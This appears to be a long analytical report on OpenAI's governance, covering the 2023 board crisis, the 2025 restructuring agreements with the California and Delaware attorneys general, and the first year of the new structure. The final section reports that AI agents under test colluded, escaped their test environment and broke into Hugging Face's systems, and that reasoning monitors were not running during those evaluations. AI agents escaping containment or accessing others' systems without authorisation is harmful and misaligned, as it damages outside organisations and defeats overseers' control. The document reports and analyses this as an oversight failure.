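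Accounts conflict on how hard Microsoft pushed. Fried and Reiter, relying on press reports from the time, say it pressed hard in private for Altman's reinstatement. According to People Matters, Nadella denied under oath that he had demanded it. Both accounts may be true, since Microsoft's offer to the staff made it much harder for the board to refuse to reinstate Altman, even without a demand.

The other investors had no vote and could not withhold computing power, but OpenAI's employees were counting on one of them, Thrive, to buy their shares. Thrive was therefore campaigning for Altman's return while its own decision about the purchase would determine whether many employees got paid.

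Microsoft also had a say in who would join OpenAI's new board. In text messages on 21 November, Altman asked its executives for their opinions of possible directors. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had opposed Diane Greene, a former Google executive (Republic World's *'Amateur City'*). He endorsed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board in 2024. Musk's lawyers presented the messages as proof of Microsoft's influence over a board on which it had no formal role. Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions, GeekWire reports.

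Nadella was right about the law, since only the existing directors could elect new ones. But those directors were choosing their successors while staff threatened to leave. The chief executive whom the new board would supervise was helping to pick its members, in consultation with OpenAI's largest investor.

### The board's silence

During those five days, the directors did not publicly explain what Altman had been less than candid about. On Monday, Nadella still knew of nothing more specific than a "breakdown in communications". He testified in 2026 that he had asked board members directly but got no clear answers, and had wondered whether there were "some jealousies". He called the board's handling of the affair "amateur city".

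The board had explained little, and other people supplied their own accounts. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". The employees' letter accused the board of negotiating in bad faith and undermining the mission. An employee deciding on Monday whether to sign could weigh the board's vague sentence about candour against losing a popular chief executive, a large payment and possibly the company itself.

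The directors had a 52-page memo, so they chose to stay silent. They may have had good reasons. Publishing the evidence would have exposed Murati, their own interim chief executive, as one of its sources, and could have led to a lawsuit from Altman. Giving Altman or Microsoft advance notice would have let him organise his supporters before the vote. But that reason for secrecy ended with the vote, so it could not justify the directors' continued silence on Saturday.

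A fuller explanation might not have changed the result. Murati knew about the complaints firsthand and still wanted Altman back once the company seemed about to collapse. Publishing the complaints would have been most likely to work on Friday, before the staff began to fear for OpenAI's survival.

### Did money defeat the board?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats the episode as an example of what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift", the tendency of public companies to abandon their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company because it plans to increase profits by polluting. Each small shareholder may dislike the plan but has little reason to refuse the money, because they know one vote won't decide the outcome. Managers who want to keep their jobs foresee this and start polluting before any bidder appears.

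OpenAI had no dispersed shareholders, and its investors couldn't vote out the board. The Harvard chapter argues that this structure guarded against pressure from shareholders but left the board exposed to employees and Microsoft. OpenAI paid both with a share of future profits, which made them what the chapter calls "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they also supply labour and computing power that the company can't do without. The company may therefore fail if they leave over a decision they object to, whereas a shareholder who objects can simply sell.

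Moran Ofir and Ronit Levine-Schnur draw a stronger conclusion in *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). They see Altman's reinstatement as evidence that nonprofit control in such structures is illusory. Directors who represent the public have no financial leverage and few resources of their own, while a star chief executive draws power from investors, the press and loyal employees, whom the board does not control.

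The superstakeholder argument fits the main facts well. It explains why investors without votes could still prevail and why the pressure came through the staff and Microsoft. It explains motives less well, as the cases of Murati and Sutskever show. The chapter also presents its account of the board's defeat as speculation.

The board had some real influence, and "illusory" is too strong a word for it. The directors removed Altman, and for five days he was not chief executive. They also obtained some concessions in the settlement. Altman and Brockman stayed off the board for the time being, and D'Angelo kept his seat, although Ofir and Levine-Schnur write that the directors who had supported the removal were dismissed. An outside law firm also examined the affair. But the board lost on whether Altman should run the company, the question it had called essential to the mission.

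### Could better preparation have changed the outcome?

WilmerHale's findings support a different explanation. According to OpenAI's summary, the directors acted quickly, without telling important stakeholders in advance, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and did not expect the dismissal to destabilise the company. The Harvard chapter similarly suggests that a board so far from the company's daily life may have misjudged how employees and Microsoft would react.

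The directors' choice of successor is the clearest sign that they prepared poorly. They appointed Murati on Friday without making sure she would defend the decision, and replaced her on Sunday. On Monday she signed the employees' letter. The directors could also have waited for the share sale to close, which would have removed one of the staff's main reasons for alarm. Telling Microsoft earlier would have been riskier, since Microsoft might have warned Altman, but a promise from the company not to recruit the staff would have helped the board a great deal.

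Hwang and Lund go further, writing that "little more than their bruised egos" justified the directors' move. The trial evidence makes that hard to accept. Sutskever may well have resented a colleague's promotion, but that doesn't explain Murati's complaints or McCauley's long list of concerns, and a 52-page memo suggests more than a sudden quarrel. Aprill and colleagues, relying on early press reports, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that the directors were doing their duty if they were assessing whether Altman was managing OpenAI in line with its charitable purposes, even if their assessment was wrong.

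The board's conduct and the money at stake can both help explain why the dismissal failed. A board with its employees' trust, a respected successor ready and a convincing public case might have kept enough of the staff to survive. But it needed those advantages only because so many people stood to lose money from its decision. The board of a charity whose employees held no shares and whose main supplier had no interest in hiring them could have made the same mistakes and still made its decision stick.

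### Did the employees protect the mission?

Hwang and Lund see the employees' revolt as a success for the nonprofit form. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, they ask why businesses controlled by nonprofits do well without shareholders to monitor the managers. They argue that a credible purpose can replace some of that monitoring. People who believe in an organisation's purpose work harder, accept lower pay and need less supervision, and they object when leaders stray from it. On this view, OpenAI's staff were enforcing the mission against a misguided board.

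Hwang and Lund contrast OpenAI with Amazon, where more than 450 employees signed a letter in 2018 asking the company to stop selling facial recognition software to the police. Amazon refused. They infer that employees can enforce a purpose more effectively where no shareholders obstruct them.

The comparison is flawed because Amazon's employees were asking their company to give up revenue, whereas OpenAI's wanted the return of a chief executive whose removal threatened the value of their shares. OpenAI's largest investor also supported its employees' letter. The 450 people at Amazon were a tiny part of its workforce, while the 730 at OpenAI were nearly all of its employees.

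OpenAI also did not meet a condition of the theory. Hwang and Lund argue that a nonprofit's purpose is credible because nobody can take the profits, and that performance-based pay can weaken people's inner motivation. OpenAI's employees held equity in a company that could pay them profits up to a cap. By the essay's reasoning, their judgment of what served the mission deserves less confidence than that of staff at an ordinary charity. Hwang and Lund concede that pressure from employees can harm an organisation.

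Later events give their reading little support. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she was worried because the new directors lacked the old ones' safety experience. At the end of 2024 she learned that her team, which studied the risks of AGI, would be dissolved. Sutskever and Murati left and founded competing companies. Fried and Reiter take these departures as a sign that the board had harmed its own mission by doing too much, though they allow that the directors may have had motives other than safety. None of this proves that OpenAI would have been safer, or would have survived, under Shear.

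### When a threat to dismiss is credible

A board that can dismiss a chief executive hopes that it will seldom have to, because the threat should be enough. But the threat works only if the chief executive believes that the board would be better off after carrying it out. Suppose the directors score each outcome by how well it serves the mission. Keeping a chief executive they distrust scores K. Dismissing him scores S if the staff stay and L if they leave, and the probability that they leave is p. Dismissal is then the better choice only if

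(1 − p)S + pL > K, or equivalently p < (S − K) / (S − L)

With invented scores of 60 for K, 80 for S and 10 for L, the limit is 20/70, or about 29%.

| Chance that the staff leave | Expected score after dismissal | Score if he stays | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73 | 60 | Dismiss |
| 25% | 62.5 | 60 | Dismiss |
| 50% | 45 | 60 | Keep |
| 90% | 17 | 60 | Keep |

A chief executive who thinks the chance of a mass departure is well above the limit can ignore the board's displeasure, even if the board has a clear legal right to remove him. The directors of November 2023 seem to have thought the chance was low. By Monday evening the letter had shown that it was close to certain, and they now had to choose between holding out, which would probably lose them the staff, and taking Altman back on whatever terms they could get. Even a director who still thought the dismissal was justified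 could reasonably choose to take him back.

Microsoft's offer hurt the board. It raised p by giving employees a safe place to go, and it lowered L because their work would continue outside the charity's control. The pending share sale and the board's silence also raised p. A successor whom the engineers respected would have lowered p, as would a second supplier of computing power that could keep the company running without Microsoft.

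Changing how staff are paid could also help. The Harvard chapter considers giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it does not, so that they would lose money by siding with a reckless chief executive. The chapter notes that someone would have to measure safety, and that a board that had drifted from the mission would be a poor choice. Some dangers may also appear only decades later, long after a three-year share award has paid out. The chapter also suggests that the company could avoid paying key people in equity by issuing bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, but few investors would want to buy them.

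Smaller interventions are easier to carry out. Employees who would resign over the removal of a chief executive may tolerate a two-month delay to a new model, especially if the board explains why. A board that could not enforce a dismissal might therefore still be able to hold back a product, if it heard about the product in time.

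## The 2025 restructuring: what two attorneys general obtained

After November 2023 the nonprofit had a mostly new board, but the nonprofit kept its legal right to manage the business. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for the nonprofit to give up that right. A new PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", according to the announcement as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. It would own shares in the PBC but have no more power over it than any other minority shareholder.

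Ten months later the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI create the PBC only after it agreed to about 20 conditions. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to choose the company's directors and approve its safety decisions. It lost the right to manage everything else and its claim to all profits above the investors' caps.

### From the December plan to the October agreements

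OpenAI wanted a new structure mainly because investors did. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), written by its lawyers, says that many potential investors had stayed away because the company couldn't offer them ordinary shares. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) reports that investors in an autumn 2024 funding round called for the changes within two years, and that those in a later round led by SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, required them by the end of 2025.

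In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to block the plan, value the nonprofit's assets and transfer them to charities independent of OpenAI. In an open letter that month, Not For Private Gain asked both states' attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control instead. It argued that no amount of money would serve the mission as well as control of a leading AI company, and that giving up this control would exceed the charity's legal powers. The attorneys general supervised the business only through the charity, so they also had their own authority to protect.

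On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Ten days later its lawyers answered the California petition, calling it a misconception that OpenAI meant to end the nonprofit's control. That description fit the May plan, but the petition was about the December one. The lawyers' answer about the charity's property was stronger. They said the nonprofit had transferred assets to the company in 2019 at a value set by independent appraisers, and had received a capped stake in addition to its claim to the surplus. They also argued that a charity may own a business that enriches other people, citing the Mozilla Foundation, whose subsidiary makes the Firefox browser.

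Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI mentions talks with both offices and with civic leaders. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped write the Not For Private Gain letters, says in 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *OpenAI* that public campaigning gave the officials the courage to take on a rich opponent. OpenAI may also have wanted to guard against a hostile takeover. Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit in February 2025, and the Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights as a defence.

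The debate then turned to what "control" would mean. Not For Private Gain warned on 12 May that a controlling shareholder can do little more than replace directors, and that replacing them might not help. A PBC's directors must balance the mission against shareholders' interests, so a new director facing the same facts might feel obliged to make the same choice as their predecessor. The letter asked the attorneys general to insist on a company charter that put the mission above every other interest.

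### Why OpenAI had to bargain

An attorney general's lawsuit could have hurt OpenAI even if it failed, because a case lasting past the end of 2025 would have made OpenAI miss SoftBank's deadline for the restructuring. Obsolete's *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, reports that SoftBank approved its remaining $22.5 billion investment as the restructuring went through, and that investors would no longer ask for $26.6 billion back.

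Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review in October 2024. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, so she did not have to rely on OpenAI's figures. Reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions also strengthened her position and Bonta's. In September 2025, the two wrote to the board that the deaths were "unacceptable" and that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely. Because of that mission, they could demand safety conditions under charity law without waiting for a law on AI.

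Both officials also had reasons to settle. OpenAI's lawyers had left open a dispute over how far California's authority reached. Its executives had told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave the state, although Altman later said he had assured Bonta that it would not leave if sued. Both states elect their attorneys general, and Bonta's agreement opens with several statements about the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to California. A lawsuit that cut off the company's funding would also have harmed the charity, because its interest in the company was nearly all it owned.

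### The two documents

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, is an agreement between Bonta's office and the nonprofit. The next day, Delaware Attorney General Jennings issued a statement of no objection, subject to listed conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026) matched the two documents paragraph by paragraph.

| Subject | California paragraph | Delaware paragraph |
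|---|---|---|
| Appointing and removing directors | 2 | 1 |
| Six reserved powers | 7 | 5 |
| Mission-only rule on safety | 8 | 6 |
| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | 9–11 | 7–9 |
| Free resources for the Foundation | 13 | 11 |
| Directors who serve only the Foundation | 14 | 12 |
| Independent majority on the company's board | 15 | 13 |
| Annual public report | 17 | 15 |
| Meetings with the attorney general | 18 | 16 |
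| 21 days' notice of major changes | 19 | 17 |

The main difference is that only California's text requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state and give notice before moving them. The mission-only rule applies to "the PBC directors" in Delaware's text and "the PBC Board" in California's, with no obvious difference in meaning.

### Who can appoint and remove directors

The Foundation's control rests on Class N stock, a class of OpenAI Group shares that only the Foundation holds. Paragraph 2 gives the holder "sole power" to appoint the company's directors and the power, but not the sole power, to remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, Article V of OpenAI Group's charter also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Obsolete and Transformer's *What you need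 to know about the OpenAI restructure* both wrongly describe the Foundation's removal power as exclusive.

A two-thirds vote would be hard to win. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the holdings at closing as 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for employees and other investors. If each share carries one vote, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their combined votes to remove a director whom the Foundation supports, and they could not do it without Microsoft. On a board of seven, they could remove two directors a year. The Foundation would then choose the replacements, so investors can't put their own candidates on the board, but a director who is strict about safety still has to consider the possibility of a removal vote.

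Catherine Bracy, a leader of the California coalition, emphasises in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that Class N stock is separate from the Foundation's 26% stake, so the Foundation could sell the whole stake and still control the board. But a sale would make its directors easier to remove. Removal would then take two-thirds of the other shareholders' votes instead of 90%, and Microsoft, with 27%, could no longer block it alone.

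Under paragraph 2, the Foundation's board can also decide to give up the Class N stock, which would end both the right to appoint directors and the reserved powers. Surrendering the stock is not on the list of events that require notice to the attorney general, but it would very probably count as a change of control. Bonta's office would then have 21 days to decide whether to sue the directors for breach of duty, but it could not veto the surrender.

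### Six decisions that need consent

Under paragraph 7, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- change the part of its charter that states the mission
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create or issue other shares that vote on the election of directors, with some exceptions for a class called Class B
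- change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder

These powers make it difficult for the company to escape the Foundation's control, but they give the Foundation no say over the budget, the chief executive's pay, contracts for data centres, lobbying, new debt, or new shares that carry no vote in director elections. MPower's lenders, by comparison, had obtained much broader consent rights. If the Foundation dislikes a business decision that has nothing to do with safety, its main remedy is to replace the directors who made it.

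### The mission-only rule

Paragraph 8 exempts "safety and security issues" from the balancing that a PBC's directors must normally do. On these issues, the company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' finances or anything else. This meets Not For Private Gain's objection on safety, because a director whom the Foundation appoints to be more careful no longer has a competing duty to protect profits.

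Suppose two more months of testing would cost shareholders $2 billion. The directors of an ordinary PBC could lawfully weigh that loss against the benefits of testing, but OpenAI Group's directors may not. They could still oppose the delay by arguing that it would endanger humanity by letting a less careful rival take the lead. The OpenAI Charter itself says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. The rule therefore still allows directors to support a quick release for other reasons, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a director's stated reason is the real one. Not For Private Gain calls on the attorneys general to require a written record, made at the time, of how the SSC reached each important decision.

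Enforcement is also uncertain. Members of the public still cannot sue OpenAI Group's directors for neglecting the mission. Whitmer thinks shareholders with at least 2% of the stock now have a better chance of winning such a suit, because the rule is in the charter. But few investors would go to court to make their company less profitable. The Foundation easily meets the 2% threshold and has a reason to sue, but most of its directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they would be suing themselves.

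The agreements also require OpenAI Group to adopt the OpenAI Charter as its principles for carrying out the mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The 80,000 Hours summary calls this promise binding, but Not For Private Gain argues that it would bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not. The memorandum supports the more cautious reading, since paragraph 4 requires the company to publish the Charter but does not specify when it must stop competing.

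### The power to halt a release

The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board. Paragraph 9 requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Paragraph 11 confirms that the committee can demand safeguards, including halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

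Delaying a product is less likely to provoke a revolt than dismissing a chief executive, but the committee has to hear about the product in time to use this power. Paragraph 10 lets the SSC's chair attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and entitles the chair to all the information those directors regularly receive and any further safety information they get. This improves on 2022, when the nonprofit's board learned of ChatGPT from social media. But the paragraph gives the chair no right to information that managers don't share with the company's board.

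The chair must not sit on OpenAI Group's board. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was the first chair under the new structure. The other three members, D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman, were dual directors, so they had to judge a release for the Foundation while also serving on the board of the company proposing it.

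The text's biggest gap is that it does not define "safety and security". It refers instead to a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024 and to the contract between the Foundation and the company, and OpenAI has published neither. A narrow reading might cover only dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A broad one might also cover chatbots that harm vulnerable users, sales to armed forces or a decision to train models faster than the company can test them. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Whitmer, suggested that the committee's power over releases would be almost unlimited if it could define the words itself. But the memorandum also requires the approval right to be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, which might limit the committee to what it was already doing.

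The same undefined words set the limits of the mission-only rule, so a narrow reading would weaken both protections. It is also unclear whether the SSC can stop a training run or the use of a model inside the company. Its oversight covers model development as well as deployment, but the strongest measure named in the text is halting a release. The Foundation's board can change the committee's authority and must give the attorney general advance notice only of material changes.

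### Staff, information and separate directors

Paragraph 13 could do more than any other to turn the Foundation's rights into real influence. OpenAI Group must give the Foundation, free of charge, the services and resources it reasonably needs for the mission, including access to staff, models and advanced research. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's consent.

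With this right, the SSC could ask for its own team of engineers to test a new model before the company's managers had written their report. But engineers who are paid by the company and hope for promotion there may not be its toughest critics, so the Foundation would also need to hire some experts independently. More importantly, its board has to want the information enough to insist on it, and in October 2025 every member except Kolter was also a director of the company.

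OpenAI says it kept the two boards nearly identical "to avoid fragmented governance". Paragraph 14 requires that, within a year, one Foundation director in addition to the SSC's chair serve only on the Foundation's board. Two directors out of eight can ask awkward questions and put objections on record, but the other six can outvote them. Not For Private Gain observes that if most Foundation directors were loyal mainly to the company, Class N stock would chiefly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their duties to each organisation, given by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

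Paragraph 15 requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. An independent director cannot be an employee or manager, or have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. But the company's board decides whether a director has such a conflict. Obsolete cites research by two watchdog groups which found that Bret Taylor, D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi each ran businesses that were customers of OpenAI or stood to benefit from its commercial work. Altman could not count as independent because he was an employee. If a stricter reviewer had also excluded those three, only four of the company's eight directors at the time would have qualified, one short of a majority.

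### What the attorneys general can still do

Several paragraphs of the memorandum keep the two offices involved. OpenAI Group must publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission (17). This goes well beyond what Delaware law requires of a PBC, though the memorandum does not specify what the report must contain. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and the company's senior managers must be available to meet it four times a year (18).

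The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares (19). Three weeks is a short time to study the sale of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the period starts only when the notice includes all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense (20). Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco (24), and neither side can end the agreement alone (27).

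How the officials use this authority will determine whether it provides more public oversight than before. Under the old structure, they could supervise the nonprofit's management of the entire business, at least in law. Their authority now covers fewer of the company's decisions. But Not For Private Gain notes that they now have scheduled meetings and a list of specific promises, whereas before they had a power they could choose to exercise. They can prove that the company failed to publish a report much more easily than they can prove that the nonprofit's directors lacked loyalty to humanity.

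### The old claim and the new share

The nonprofit exchanged its claim to the surplus above the caps for 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion at closing. As before, V is the value that the company has to distribute and C is the sum of the capped claims. The old claim was worth V − C once V exceeded C, and the new share is worth 0.26V. The new share is worth more if

0.26V > V − C, or equivalently V < C / 0.74

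OpenAI has never published C. If it was $300 billion, an invented figure, the two claims are equal when V is about $405 billion.

| Value to distribute (V) | Old claim, with C at $300 billion | New 26% share |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | $26 billion |
| $300 billion | Nothing | $78 billion |
| $405 billion | $105 billion | $105 billion |
| $852 billion | $552 billion | $222 billion |
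| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in June 2026. At that valuation, the exchange favoured the charity only if C was more than about $630 billion. At the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, C had to be more than $370 billion.

But a valuation is an estimate, and uncertainty about the future made the old claim more valuable. If V were certain to be $400 billion, the old claim would be worth $100 billion and the new share $104 billion. If V had an even chance of being $800 billion or nothing, the new share would still be worth $104 billion on average, but the old claim would be worth $250 billion. People who expected AGI to create enormous wealth therefore had the most reason to object to the exchange.

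The comparison omits several factors. The nonprofit's own capped stake, which press reports in 2023 put at about 2%, would have added to its old income, while the reported yearly increases in the caps would have reduced the surplus. The new share will shrink as the company issues more stock. But the Foundation can sell shares and make grants now, whereas its claim to the surplus might have paid nothing for decades.

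The comparison also assumes that V would have been the same under either structure, which OpenAI denies. If the company would have reached only $400 billion with the caps but reached $852 billion without them, the charity gained $122 billion by giving them up. Obsolete quotes the economist Luigi Zingales, who doubted that a cap of 100 times an investor's money did much to discourage investment. But later investors seem to have had much lower caps, which would have discouraged it more. OpenAI could have raised those caps instead of removing them. Lovely suspects that investors wanted the caps gone because they now saw a real chance of reaching them.

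The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares at a set price, which pays out if OpenAI Group's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares it covers. According to a report in The Information that Obsolete cites, the warrant could bring the Foundation hundreds of billions of dollars at a valuation of $5 trillion. With C at $300 billion, that would fill only part of the $3.4 trillion gap in the table. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed. Because the warrant's value depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, it rewards sustained growth more than an early launch, but it still gives the charity a financial reason to prefer expansion.

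Ordinary shares have a similar effect on a smaller scale. When the surplus was a distant prospect, a delay that cost shareholders $2 billion might have cost the charity nothing. The Foundation now holds a 26% stake, so the same delay would cost it $520 million. The mission-only rule forbids directors to consider shareholders' financial interests, but the Foundation is itself a shareholder, and its directors may find it hard to ignore the medical research grants that money could fund.

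### The loss of AGI

The nonprofit also gave up its special authority over AGI, a technology that Microsoft's licence had excluded. OpenAI Group can now sell AGI like any other product, subject to the SSC's approval and the Foundation's power to choose directors. According to 80,000 Hours, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology now last until 2032, even if AGI is achieved before then. Fortune (2025) reports that its rights to confidential research methods end sooner, in 2030 or when AGI is verified.

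Microsoft could have blocked the restructuring, so OpenAI needed its agreement as well as the two states'. Under the deal, Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud supplier, although OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. The charity lost its strongest legal leverage over Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, but OpenAI gained some freedom to buy computing power elsewhere, which could matter in a crisis like the one in November 2023.

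### Was it a good bargain?

OpenAI says its mission needs a company that can compete. Its lawyers argued that rivals with no charitable purpose were spending tens of billions of dollars a year, and that a weaker OpenAI would leave AGI to them. On this view, ordinary shares raise the necessary money, Class N stock keeps the charity in charge, and the Foundation becomes one of the richest charities in history. Jennings said the commitments put safety first and preserved the nonprofit's control. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) similarly presents the concessions as a guarantee that charitable assets will serve their intended purpose.

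The critics compare the deal with what the charity already had. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, estimates that hundreds of billions of dollars moved from the charity to investors. Mowshowitz says people who call the result a victory are measuring it against the December plan, as if a mugger had demanded all of someone's money and settled for half. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had urged both states to reject an earlier proposal for a $100 billion stake. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had in practice been operating as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

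Not For Private Gain found the outcome contrary to the charitable mission but a "substantial improvement" on the original plan. It regretted that the mission does not come first in areas such as lobbying. Whitmer called the outcome a bad deal compared with what OpenAI should have been.

The attorneys general prevented the charity from becoming a minority shareholder with no role in AI safety. They also obtained rights to information, staff and regular reports that the old board had not secured, despite its complete legal control. The financial terms are harder to defend, at least without the figures for C and the warrant, which the public has never seen.

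Separating safety decisions from commercial ones may turn out to be the most harmful concession. A company can create dangers through decisions that look purely commercial. If it borrows heavily to build data centres, for example, it may need to release new models quickly to pay its debts. OpenAI Group's directors could weigh shareholders' profits when they approved the borrowing, and the Foundation would have no right to veto it. The SSC could intervene later, when a finished model was waiting for release and the company needed the money.

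## The first year of OpenAI's new structure, October 2025 to late 2026

Most of what outsiders know about the SSC's work comes from Musk's lawsuit. On 12 May 2026 Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for more information before its final review, and waiting for the answers had delayed the model. Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the trial transcript.

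Bret Taylor, who chairs both the Foundation's board and the company's, described the Foundation differently at the same trial. Asked whether it had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He said the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". Taylor was right that the 2025 agreements don't require the Foundation to do research, but his description omits its responsibility under those agreements for checking the company's safety decisions.

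### The delays

Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the SSC has some real influence. The old board learned of ChatGPT from social media, whereas the committee reviewed models before their release, and its reviews delayed some of them. Asking for missing test data is also a low-risk way for the committee to use its power, because it delays a product only until the committee gets an answer, and hardly anyone would resign over it.

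It is harder to tell how much influence the committee has. Not For Private Gain found no details of when or why it had used its powers. The SSC existed before the restructuring, so some of the delays may have happened under the old structure. A three-month delay imposed on managers who want to launch would also show much more influence than a week's wait for a test result. The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked them to give up much.

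OpenAI's written procedure gives managers the first decision on safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rulebook for severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a new model. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions. When the committee reviewed the o1 model in 2024, OpenAI said the committee would keep receiving regular reports on technical assessments and on how models behaved after release, and would also meet the company's safety and security teams.

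About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) coverage of Kolter's testimony. They work for the company and keep its managers well informed (a high e, in Aghion and Tirole's terms). How well informed the committee is (its E) depends largely on what the same people pass on.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

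The incident tested the new structure because it involved safety, the area where the Foundation had kept the most authority. Not For Private Gain pieced together what OpenAI's staff had known and decided beforehand.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | A team at OpenAI noticed that agents meant to work separately were communicating, but did not understand the significance |
| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to a test and advised that stopping it "was not required" |
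| 4 July | The agents crashed an internal server |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests after a repair |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible |

Not For Private Gain could not establish what the SSC knew on any of these dates. It is not public whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures, or whether it took part in the decision to resume testing on 7 July. The only role OpenAI has described came afterwards, when it said the SSC would oversee the investigation.

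It seems more likely that nobody told the committee about the June warning than that it knew and let the tests continue. The staff who saw the early signs did not grasp what they meant, so they would have had little reason to alert a committee of directors. In that case, the committee's right to information was of no use when it was most needed. Paragraph 10 of the memorandum entitles Kolter to the information that the company's directors receive, but the directors would not receive a warning that engineers did not pass on. If the committee did know about the warning, it misjudged the danger.

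The committee's clearest power, to halt a release, did not help because OpenAI had not released these models. The mission-only rule is broader. According to the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), it covers safety and security issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", which surely include testing a dangerous model. But the rule governs what the company's directors consider when making decisions, and here employees seem to have made the important decisions. In such cases, the rule can protect the mission only if the directors set policies for the staff and check that the staff follow them.

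One of the failures was the kind a well-advised committee could have found. OpenAI had publicly stressed the importance of monitoring AI systems it used internally. Yet its automatic monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Directors do not need to be experts on hacking to ask which tests run without monitoring, but part-time directors are more likely to ask if someone on their own staff is assigned to look for gaps.

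Weak oversight by the Foundation can't fully explain OpenAI's incident. Anthropic and Meta aren't controlled by charities, but their models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, according to Not For Private Gain, which considers OpenAI's incident the most serious.

### Who decided on the pauses?

OpenAI became more cautious after July. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it announced on 18 August that it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources toward safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave as reasons the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra,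 an upcoming model, might be capable enough at hacking to reach "Critical", the highest risk level in the Preparedness Framework. The company restarted the run on 28 August.

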